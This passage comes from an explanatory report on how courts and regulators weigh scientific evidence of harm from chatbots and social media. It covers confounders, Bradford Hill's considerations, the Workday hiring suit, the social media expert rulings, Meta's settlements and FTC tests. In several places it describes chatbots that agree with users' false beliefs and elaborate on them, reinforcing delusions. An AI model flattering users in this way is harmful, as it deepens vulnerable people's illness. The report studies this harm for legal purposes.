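All these calculations assume that users and non-users are otherwise alike. Green and colleagues use a hypothetical study to show how badly wrong that assumption can be. In the study, heavy drinkers get emphysema, a lung disease, at twice the rate of others. Of the 739 drinkers, 592 smoke, compared with 111 of the 471 non-drinkers. When the researchers compare smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, the relative risk falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so smoking accounts for the whole difference. Epidemiologists call a factor like this a confounder.

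Mental illness could confound studies of chatbot harm if people who are lonely or already unwell are more likely to use chatbots. An early symptom such as sleeplessness might also lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot, so that the illness causes the use. Researchers can compare people with similar medical histories, ideally following them from before they first use the product. They can't ethically assign people to a chatbot they believe to be dangerous, but they could ask randomly chosen users to cut down.

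Green and colleagues also warn against dismissing a study merely because an unknown confounder might exist. People who wanted to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer used that argument. The better question is whether a confounder could plausibly explain the result.

Once researchers have an association they can't explain away, many turn to nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots cause delusions.

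| Consideration | Question about chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common are delusions among users? |
| Consistency | Do different researchers get the same result in different places? |
| Specificity | Is chatbot use linked to delusions in particular, or to every kind of distress? |
| Temporality | Did people start using the chatbot before their delusions began? |
| Dose and response | Do people who use it more have more delusions? |
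| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism, such as a chatbot that agrees with a false belief and elaborates on it? |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what psychiatrists already know about delusions? |
| Experiment | Do delusions become rarer when people stop, or when the company makes the chatbot less agreeable? |
| Analogy | Does something similar happen between people, as when one person comes to share another's delusion? |

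Only temporality is required, since a cause can't come after its effect. Epidemiologists don't add up the other considerations to get a score. Green and colleagues stress that the considerations are for interpreting an association that a study has already found, and most courts have been unimpressed by experts who applied them without such an association. Disturbing transcripts may show a plausible mechanism, and psychiatrists can supply an analogy, but neither can replace a comparison between users and non-users.

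Dose is unusually hard to define for a chatbot. For a toxic substance, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines it as the amount that enters the body, counting both the size and the length of the exposure. Researchers can count hours of chatbot use, but an hour of fixing code is different from an hour of discussing a secret mission. If they found no link between hours and delusions, they might have measured the wrong thing.

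### Ruling out other causes

To apply group research to one plaintiff, medical experts often list the possible causes of the person's condition and try to eliminate all but one, a method lawyers call differential etiology. Suppose a man who used a chatbot for months comes to believe he has discovered a new law of physics. A psychiatrist might list bipolar disorder, drug use, a side effect of medication, lack of sleep and the chatbot as possible causes, then try to rule some of them out using medical records, blood tests and interviews with relatives.

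A psychiatrist can list the chatbot as a possible cause of a patient's condition only if there is evidence of general causation, meaning that chatbots can cause that condition. Ruling out the other listed causes also proves less than it seems to when doctors often can't explain the condition, because the true cause may not be on the list.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe illness as the result of several component causes that together are enough to produce it. The man's breakdown might have needed an inherited tendency, a week of poor sleep and a chatbot that praised his theory. If removing any one of them would have kept him well, each was a cause. His expert therefore only has to show that bipolar disorder probably would not have produced this breakdown without the chatbot, and doesn't have to rule the disorder out.

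He would have an advantage that few asbestos victims had, because the chat log records each message and when it was sent. A psychiatrist could see whether he or the chatbot first proposed the grand theory, and whether he was already awake at four in the morning before the conversations turned strange. The log could just as easily help the company if it showed that his delusion was fully formed before he started using the chatbot.

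### What makes chatbots hard to study

A drug stays the same for decades, but companies may change a chatbot every month, so an expert who relies on a year-long study will have to argue that the plaintiff's version behaved like the versions studied. Frequent changes can also help researchers identify causes, if they know the dates. If a company makes its chatbot much less flattering and crises then fall among users but not among non-users, that is fairly good evidence that the flattery caused some of the crises.

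The product also differs from one user to the next. Suppose one user in ten gets replies that reinforce a delusion and has six times the usual risk, while everyone else has the usual risk. The relative risk for all users is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5, the same as in the first example. For the users who get those replies, the attributable share is five sixths. A study that treats all users as equally exposed would miss this and make plaintiffs whose logs contain such replies seem to have a much weaker case than they do. But a user who is already deluded may prompt those replies, so researchers would still have to establish whether the delusion or the replies came first.

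Outside researchers rarely see a company's logs, so they may have to recruit users willing to donate their conversations, and those volunteers may not be typical users.

### The tools that Matias and Penney suggest

Researchers who study social media have faced many of the same obstacles. CAT Lab's *Building Bridges for Science in Technology Litigation* (2025) describes a January 2024 workshop that brought together scientists, lawyers and regulators. Two of those involved, the lab's founder J. Nathan Matias and the law professor Jonathon Penney, later argued in *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (2025) that lawyers often call scientists only after they have decided what a case is about, when it is too late to plan the case around what research can prove.

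*Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes seven sets of tools from the article. The one most relevant to specific causation comes from environmental lawyers, who build a chain of evidence using different experts for different links. In a chatbot case, an epidemiologist could testify that the product raises the risk of delusions, an engineer could explain how the plaintiff's version produced its replies, and a psychiatrist could testify about the plaintiff, so no single witness would have to infer a diagnosis from a population study.

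Matias and Penney also point out that scientists usually study the effects of a given cause, while courts start from an injury and look for its cause. They suggest combining randomized trials, quasi-experiments (which use events such as a sudden product change in place of random assignment) and simulations. Simulations could suit chatbots well because researchers can run a plaintiff's messages through the old model again if the company still has it.

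They want experts to base general claims on systematic reviews, in which researchers use a fixed method to collect all the studies on a question. This keeps lawyers from choosing only the convenient studies, as Brandeis's team did. But a new product may have few studies to review, and Matias and Penney worry that companies will "delay accountability by commissioning new research rather than fixing problems". If courts always waited for a review, a fast-changing product could injure people for years before anyone had to answer for it.

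Another of Matias and Penney's tools concerns the size of an effect. One study found that 3 percent of YouTube users saw extremist content without subscribing to it, which YouTube considered too low to be a concern. On a platform with a billion users, 3 percent would be 30 million people. Matias and Penney add that courts tend to think of technology use as a dose, although the effects don't rise steadily with use.

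Two more of the tools mostly serve purposes other than proving causation. Lawyers can document cases where a company avoided research or ignored its own findings, which helps prove negligence, and courts could use settlement money to pay for independent studies. The remaining tool, the audit study, is used to detect discrimination. Researchers send an employer or an algorithm applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's apparent sex, and compare the results.

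### When the group difference is the claim

Statistics have also failed to prove discrimination in some cases. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that a study had found racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences, but held that the pattern did not prove discrimination in Warren McCleskey's own case. His constitutional claim required proof that someone had intentionally discriminated against him.

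Employment law also allows a claim of disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. The plaintiffs show that an employer's practice excludes a protected group at a higher rate. Under the main federal statute, the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if it does, it can lose if the plaintiffs identify a less discriminatory alternative that it refused to adopt.

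If a hiring program passed 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the women's pass rate would be 30 percent and the men's 50 percent, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

A significance test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Of the 400 applicants, 160 (40 percent) passed. If sex made no difference, the gap between two groups of 200 would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 4.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 20 points is 4.1 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in 20,000 samples. Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign that chance is not the explanation.

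Both measures are needed. If 6 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, pass rates of 48 percent for women and 50 percent for men would be almost nine standard deviations apart, even though the ratio of 0.96 looks harmless.

These plaintiffs could win as a group in circumstances where injured chatbot users, suing individually, would lose. At the men's pass rate, 100 women would have passed instead of 60, so the gap accounts for 40 of the program's 140 rejections of women, or 29 percent. By the logic of the doubling rule, no individual woman could show that she was probably one of the 40. Disparate-impact law doesn't require that showing to prove the practice unlawful. Once the group has won, the employer usually has to show that it would have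 rejected a particular woman anyway to avoid paying her.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of this theory for AI is Derek Mobley's February 2023 suit against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases. Workday denies this.

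Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday can be sued as an "agent" because its customers had plausibly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 Lin allowed a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 and over, who each have to opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at that stage is low.

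Workday lost several more rulings in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she kept the California claims in the case in June and denied Workday an early appeal in July. But the plaintiffs lost an important dispute over evidence when the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. If other AI companies run their safety tests through their lawyers, injured users may get less evidence from discovery than they hoped.

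The plaintiffs asked Lin on September 14 to certify a class action. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and also asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The court has not yet ruled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data from discovery don't include it. If that is right, the age claim still lacks the comparison of pass rates that a disparate-impact case normally starts with.

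Workday also compares exposed and unexposed applicants. It says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applicants of any age would be rejected with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would measure whether the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants is wider at the 112 employers than at the others.

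Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, private suits like this one matter more now because an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority.

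## How did courts treat the research in the social media cases?

A jury hears about relative risks or Bradford Hill's considerations only if a judge lets an expert present them. The best guide to how judges may rule on chatbot research is the social media litigation, several thousand suits in which young people, parents, school districts and states blame Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for harming children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the cases in Los Angeles, which are grouped under the same California procedure now used for the suits against OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in Oakland, oversees the federal cases.

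### The tests for expert evidence

Federal judges used to ask mainly whether an expert's field accepted the expert's method. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug that families blamed for birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to examine the reasoning themselves. They may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

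Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert must be qualified and able to help the jury, must base the opinion on sufficient facts or data, and must have used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show the judge that these requirements are more likely than not met. The drafting committee added that wording because many judges were leaving juries to decide whether the expert had enough data and had applied the method properly.

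The judge decides whether the expert used a reliable method, not whether the expert is right, so an opinion reached by such a method can be admissible even if the judge doubts it.

California's test for expert testimony comes from Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012). A judge excludes an opinion if it rests on material that experts can't reasonably use, the material doesn't support it, or it is speculative. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) likens this test to Daubert. The two overlap, but California has not adopted the 2023 federal wording, and Kuhl did not have to follow federal rulings.

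### Can the research separate design from content?

In September 2025, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled in *Social Media Cases* on eleven experts the plaintiffs wanted to call on general causation. She allowed ten to testify, some with limits.

The companies based their main objection on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post. Under that law, a plaintiff can't recover damages for Instagram's display of a harmful video, but may recover for a negligent design feature. The companies argued that the experts' studies measured the effects of social media as a whole, including the videos, and so could not show that design features caused any harm.

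Kuhl answered that plaintiffs have to show that design was a substantial factor in their injuries, but don't have to rule out content as a cause. An expert on general causation doesn't have to separate the effects of design from those of content, because the jury decides what caused the particular plaintiff's injuries. She compared this to the case of a wrongly fired employee who becomes depressed while also going through a divorce. Juries separate causes like these all the time, even if it is hard.

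She also thought the mixed studies helped the plaintiffs. She wrote that if researchers find harm without regard to what teenagers were watching, this "tends to suggest" that features common to all the platforms are responsible.

That inference is weak. A survey that links hours of use to depression without recording what people saw may have measured the average effect of that content. Defense lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist on the plaintiffs' side, whether she knew of any study that showed two groups the same posts with different features. She couldn't name one, and said content and features are intertwined. Such an experiment would have answered the companies' objection much better than Kuhl's inference did. Kuhl's legal answer is stronger, because it leaves the jury, rather than the expert, to separate the effects of features from those of content.

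### New harms and unfinished research

Kuhl relied heavily on Garner v. BNSF Railway, a 2024 California appeals decision about a railroad worker who died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. His son blamed diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded all three of the son's causation experts, partly because no study linked exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that few researchers had looked for a link. Quoting an earlier opinion, it said the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose their day in court just because the medical literature is incomplete.

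One of the experts, Dr. Salmon, had estimated between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people with the father's exposure. He concluded that exhaust was more likely than not a cause of the lymphoma. Roughly 2 percent of Americans, or 20,000 per million, develop this lymphoma at some point. Even if every extra cancer had been a lymphoma, the risk would have risen by less than a fifth, well short of the doubling that some courts demand. The appeals court still allowed him to testify before a jury.

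Garner is about as favorable a decision as people suing over a new product can get. But it doesn't excuse an expert who handles the existing studies badly, and the companies cited Onglyza Product Cases (2023) to make that point. Patients in that case claimed that saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, had caused heart failure. Their expert had a large randomized trial in which more people on the drug than on a placebo were hospitalized for heart failure. The researchers who ran it had warned that the result was unexpected and might be a false positive, because they had tested for many outcomes at once.

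The expert admitted that the trial's result could have been chance, yet concluded from this trial alone that the drug was the cause. He left out observational studies that found no such link, and used animal studies he conceded he was not qualified to analyze. The trial judge also found defects in his handling of six of Bradford Hill's nine considerations. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude him.

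A randomized trial is better evidence of causation than most of what the social media experts had. He lost because he relied on one surprising result and ignored the rest of the research. The experts in Judge Kuhl's court had weaker studies but many more of them, and they addressed most of the contrary findings.

### How one expert reached his opinion

Gary Goldfield, a senior research scientist, concluded in five steps that the platforms cause or contribute to mental health harm among young people.

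1. He searched the previous five years of research using terms he had fixed in advance, following PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting such reviews.
2. He kept only meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They covered one-time surveys, studies that followed the same people over time, and experiments.
3. He took into account the ratings of quality and bias that many of the meta-analyses included. Most rated the studies as moderate to high in quality.
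4. He applied the Bradford Hill considerations to the pooled results, adding other research he knew of.
5. He compared his conclusions with the companies' internal research and documents.

The companies objected that Goldfield had not done a Bradford Hill analysis since graduate school, that many of the studies relied on teenagers' own reports of how much they used social media, and that he had not weighed the benefits. Kuhl thought a jury could consider these objections. The companies also said he had left out one of his own studies and a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which they thought contradicted him. The report had found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Goldfield said he had read the report and disagreed with it. The plaintiffs explained that his own study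 was not a meta-analysis.

Goldfield's search improved on Brandeis's method because he had to take whatever his search terms found, including meta-analyses that contradicted his view. The extra research in the fourth step partly undid this improvement, because he drew it from a collection of studies he had built up over the years, and nobody else could check how he had chosen them.

Other experts relied on figures that look small. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician, cited a federal survey in which high school students who used social media frequently had a 35 percent higher risk of persistent sadness, or a relative risk of 1.35. No plaintiff could win on those numbers alone. Even if social media caused the whole difference, about 26 percent of the sad frequent users would be extra cases, by the formula for the attributable share, and Christakis acknowledged that sad students might use social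 media more.

The psychologist Jean Twenge had to address a well-known 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who had found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being and thought it too small to matter. Twenge replied that the result pointed in the same direction as other studies, and that the paper was mostly about screen time in general. Squaring the correlation shows that hours on social media account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in well-being. In the video-game case, Justice Scalia dismissed as minuscule effects of about 0.2, which account for 4 percent. But he was deciding whether California had justified a restriction on speech, while Kuhl only had to decide whether a jury could hear Twenge explain her reasoning.

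### What Kuhl excluded

Kuhl set limits on several witnesses, mostly to stop them from testifying outside their fields.

| Witness | Background | What the witness may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Goldfield | Research scientist | Say that the companies knew or should have known that children are more vulnerable |
| Kara Bagot | Child and adolescent psychiatrist | Say what the companies intended or should have known |
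| Arturo Béjar | Former head of a safety team at Facebook | Say as an expert that social media causes mental illness, though he may explain how its features encourage excessive use |
| Drew Cingel | Communication researcher | Define medical diagnoses |
| Eva Telzer | Neuroscientist | Rely directly on unpublished work if she has withheld data that the companies requested |
| Lotte Rubæk | Clinical psychologist in Denmark | Testify on general causation at all |

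Rubæk had worked in child and adolescent mental health for at least sixteen years, led a team that treats young people who harm themselves, and sat on a Meta advisory board on suicide and self-injury. She had not systematically reviewed the research on how platform features affect children in general, or done any of her own. The plaintiffs argued that she had become an expert by treating patients. Kuhl accepted that Rubæk could judge what had contributed to one patient's illness, but saw no method by which clinical work could show that notifications, for example, cause self-harm.

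Psychiatrists who have treated patients with delusions involving chatbots could face the same objection. They may be the first to notice a problem, and their observations may help establish specific causation, but under Kuhl's reasoning they would need to review the research properly before testifying that chatbots can cause delusions.

Kuhl did let the experts discuss internal company documents. She reasoned that anyone studying a drug's side effects would want to see the manufacturer's records.

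### The acetaminophen litigation

The social media companies' best authority was a 2023 federal decision about acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. Families claimed that mothers who took it while pregnant had children with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the judge in that case criticized all the families' experts for "transdiagnostic" analysis, which combined autism, ADHD and other developmental disorders instead of giving separate opinions on autism and ADHD. She thought this obscured the question of causation, and she found many other faults in one expert's use of the Bradford Hill criteria.

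The social media experts had also combined different harms, including depression, anxiety, eating disorders and loneliness. Kuhl distinguished the acetaminophen case because the families there sought damages for only two conditions, which few studies had linked to the drug, while the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of emotional harm. Twenge had testified that the outcomes she studied rise and fall together, so researchers can treat them as one measure of well-being.

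This is reasonable for depression and unhappiness, but less convincing for eating disorders. It also means that plaintiffs who allege many kinds of harm can use research that would be too general for plaintiffs who allege one. Lawyers in chatbot cases probably can't count on that, because delusions, suicide attempts and dependence on a companion app are quite different injuries, and a federal judge may well want separate evidence on each.

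Federal judges can also be less patient than the Garner court when research is missing. In suits that blame metals in baby food for autism and ADHD, the plaintiffs could not identify any study of whether food can cause either condition. Their experts relied on research about lead and arsenic from any source. The judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the experts could reliably extrapolate from that research.

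### The federal social media cases

Gonzalez Rogers faced the argument about content and design in a suit by the Breathitt County school district in rural Kentucky. The district said that students' compulsive use of the platforms had forced it to spend money and staff time. In her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, February 9, 2026), she refused to decide the case for the companies without a trial. She was ruling on whether the district had enough evidence, not on whether its experts met Rule 702.

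She had earlier held that Section 230 and the First Amendment blocked the schools from basing claims on many features, including endless feeds, notification timing, and algorithms that promote addictive use. The schools could still sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls, a lack of optional time limits, and obstacles to deleting an account. Much of the research concerns the blocked features. Goldfield had named infinite scrolling and personalized feeds among the causes of harm, and Kuhl let him say so.

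The companies argued that evidence could not count if it failed to separate permitted from blocked features. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because Kentucky law required only that the permitted defects be a substantial factor in the harm, which the district could prove with circumstantial evidence. Daily Journal's *Judge to instruct jury daily on content limits in social media* (2026) reports that she planned to address the risk of confusion by reminding jurors every day which theories could support liability.

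Most of the evidence she cited on causation came from the companies' own files. Parents supervised only 0.15 percent of young people's Facebook accounts and 0.38 percent of their Instagram accounts. Meta projected that more than 99 percent of teenage Instagram users would not use its tool for limiting screen time. TikTok estimated that more than 4.7 million of its American users were underage. She cited outside studies of screen time mainly to show what TikTok knew.

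In a 2021 survey, 19.2 percent of Breathitt sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes. Teachers estimated how many minutes of teaching they lost to it on a typical day. From figures like these, an expert estimated that the lost staff time was worth between $2.2 million and $3 million over several years. Direct costs, such as phone storage and monitoring software, came to less than $65,000. Teachers' memories of minutes lost years earlier are poor data, but Gonzalez Rogers left it to the jury to decide how much weight to give them.

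Nine days later, she refused to exclude six experts on the disruption and its costs, according to Law360's *In re*, a running summary of the federal docket. In March she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' witnesses. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that this prevented the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. Rule 702 applies to both sides, so an expert who testifies that a product is safe also needs a reliable method.

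Kuhl's court also limited the defense. Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Los Angeles judge excluded part of an expert analysis that Snap had submitted late. But the companies could still dispute specific causation. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) notes that an April ruling let them use sensitive evidence about other possible causes of a plaintiff's problems.

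### The defense lawyers' complaint

Lawyers who defend companies think the judges admitted too much. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarizes an article on the federal cases by three of the firm's attorneys. They argue that Gonzalez Rogers let in general causation testimony despite objections that the experts relied on research about social media as a whole, went beyond its findings and did not connect it to particular features. In their view, she left to the jury questions that the 2023 amendment assigns to judges. They contrast this with federal cases over Sig Sauer pistols and the blood-pressure drug valsartan, in which judges excluded experts after looking closely at how they had applied their methods.

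The complaint has some force. If no study isolates a feature, an expert who blames that feature is extrapolating, and under Rule 702 a federal judge has to decide whether the extrapolation is reliable rather than leave the question to cross-examination. Kuhl repeatedly told the companies to raise problems on cross-examination, but the same complaint against her would be weaker because she was applying Sargon and Garner.

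But some of the companies' objections were disagreements with the experts' conclusions, and the companies damaged their credibility by overstating them. Kuhl found that a sentence they attributed to Telzer, citing a YouTube video, did not appear in the video. She wrote more than once that such errors did not inspire confidence in the companies' arguments.

### Verdicts and a dismissal

The first Los Angeles trial concerned a young woman identified as K.G.M. Snap settled with her shortly before it began, and TikTok did so the night before jury selection, according to Law360. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, had failed to warn her of the risks of using their platforms, and awarded $6 million. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) breaks this down into $3 million in compensation, plus punitive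 damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The verdict is under appeal.

A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay far more, $375 million, in a suit by the state. The case largely concerned what Meta had told the public about children's safety, including the risk of sexual exploitation, so the state did not need to prove that Instagram had made a particular child ill. A judge was to decide the state's separate claim of public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large, in a later phase.

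The next Los Angeles case ended very differently. Law360 reported on July 1 that the plaintiff, known as R.K.C., had settled in principle with TikTok. His claims against Meta ended in a dismissal, and Meta paid him nothing. The general research and Meta's internal documents were much the same as in K.G.M.'s case, so the facts about R.K.C. or the lawyers' tactics probably explain the different outcome. Because Meta paid nothing in this test case, it also has less reason to offer generous settlements in the thousands of other cases.

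### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest result came from the federal case that 29 states filed against Meta in 2023. The states asked for as much as $1.4 trillion in penalties, while Meta suggested $4 million. Gonzalez Rogers called the states' figure "unreasonable" and said Meta's was "not even a slap on the hand," according to Law360. She planned to decide the claims herself with help from an eight-member advisory jury. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

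Meta agreed to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, gives the total as $17 billion, and Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* gives "up to $17.1 billion." The extra $0.1 billion is probably due to rounding. California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. If other states' shares vary by the same proportion, the minimum total would be around $12 billion. The maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

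Accounts also differ on the number of states because more joined the settlement than joined the federal suit. The coalition has 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico, Texas and Florida are not among them.

The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. It would require Meta to make several changes to Facebook and Instagram for users under 18.

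- **Time limits.** Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day and block use between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- **Notifications.** Meta must block them by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours.
- **Appearance and approval.** Minors will not see counts of likes or filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
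- **Feeds.** Minors can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalized.
- **Oversight.** Meta must improve its age checks, answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and give an independent auditor broad access to its information.

Some of these terms go beyond what courts had allowed. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that the school districts could not base their claims on Meta's failure to set default time limits or block use at night. In February a judge had blocked Virginia's law limiting minors' daily use. Virginia then joined a settlement in which Meta agreed to a daily limit. For states that want safer chatbots, a lawsuit may secure design rules that a statute could not.

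### Research or company documents?

The research was necessary in the personal injury cases. If Kuhl had excluded all the general causation experts, K.G.M. would have had great difficulty proving that Instagram or YouTube can injure anyone, and her case could have ended before a jury saw any internal emails. But the research Kuhl allowed was modest, and none of it could show what had happened to K.G.M.

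Company documents probably had more effect than the research on how much the companies paid. Half of K.G.M.'s award was punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. An internal message can be much stronger evidence of malice than a meta-analysis. In the Breathitt case, Gonzalez Rogers quoted a Meta employee who wanted to optimize for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk in the middle of Chemistry," which a jury can understand without an expert.

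Plaintiffs got such material only through discovery, and with difficulty. According to Law360, Meta first claimed that more than 73,000 documents were privileged, then handed them over months after discovery had closed. The federal judge overseeing discovery also ordered Meta to produce new figures on how long people spend on its apps, after the states said it had skewed the earlier figures downward. Independent researchers studying heavy use would have had no way to correct those figures.

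The effect of the executives' testimony is harder to judge. Ortutay reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying the evening before the states announced their settlement, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to follow. Meta may have wanted to keep Zuckerberg off the stand. It also faced a judge who had called its $4 million estimate too low, and dozens of states that could bring further trials. Any of these could explain the timing, and we can't tell from the settlement whether the judge would have found the states' research convincing.

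## What must regulators and state attorneys general prove?

The states that sued Meta relied mainly on consumer-protection statutes. Every state has one, and most resemble the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A state can win with either a deception claim, which concerns what a company tells people, or an unfairness claim, which concerns what its practices do to them.

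### Deception and unfairness

In an FTC case, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed, though some states require more.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers without testing it can therefore break the law even if the chatbot turns out to be safe. A lack of research can count against the company in an FTC case, though it usually weakens an injured person's suit for damages.

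Unfairness depends much more on harm. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. It added that emotional distress alone ordinarily isn't enough, which could be a problem for claims about dependence on companion chatbots.

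The deception and unfairness tests can lead to different results. In its International Harvester decision (1984), the FTC considered tractors whose hot fuel could spurt out and catch fire when a driver opened the cap. Among about 1.3 million tractors, one person had died and at least eleven others had been burned. The FTC decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, because a tractor with such a rare problem was still reasonably fit for use. But it found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a proper warning would have cost little. These few injuries were enough because nobody doubted that the fuel had caused them. A state that blames a chatbot for delusions will have more trouble proving causation.

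Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot always refers people in crisis to help, but the chatbot fails to do so in 80 of the company's 1,000 simulated test conversations. A state can prove that the claim is false without finding an injured user. To prove unfairness, the state also needs to know how many real users write to the chatbot while in crisis. If there are 10,000 a year and the failure rate is the same, 800 get no referral. Some of them would find help anyway, and others would be harmed whatever the chatbot wrote. The state has to estimate how many additional injuries the failures cause, then weigh them against the chatbot's benefits, including any help the other 9,200 got from their referrals.

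### How a judge applied the tests to Meta

In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied state versions of these tests. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence to send the 29 states' case against Meta to trial.

The states had alleged that more than a hundred statements were deceptive. In one, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Congress in 2021 that he didn't believe the research suggested that Meta's products were addictive. Meta argued that such statements could not be false because the standard diagnostic manuals don't list social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Meta had denied in general terms that its apps were addictive, without mentioning a diagnosis. People could reasonably take this to mean that Meta had not designed the apps to make teenagers use them compulsively,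 and the states could try to disprove that claim.

Her reasoning could help states in chatbot cases. If a company assures the public that its chatbot doesn't reinforce delusions, a court could find the assurance false before psychiatrists agree on a name for the condition.

Much of the evidence that Meta's statements were false came from Meta itself. A 2023 company presentation reported that 56 percent of teenage Instagram users in a survey found it difficult to manage their time on social media. The survey had no comparison group, so it is poor evidence that Instagram caused the difficulty. The presentation is better evidence that Meta's public denials were misleading, because it shows what the company's own staff were reporting, although it can't show what Mosseri knew two years earlier.

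According to Meta, thirteen of the states require some proof of knowledge. The company argued that one employee's belief doesn't prove what another knew when speaking in public. On knowledge, Gonzalez Rogers relied on earlier documents, including a 2019 email to Mark Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, about problematic use and "increasing scientific evidence" of harm to well-being. A study sent to an executive can therefore help prove knowledge even while scientists are still arguing about it.

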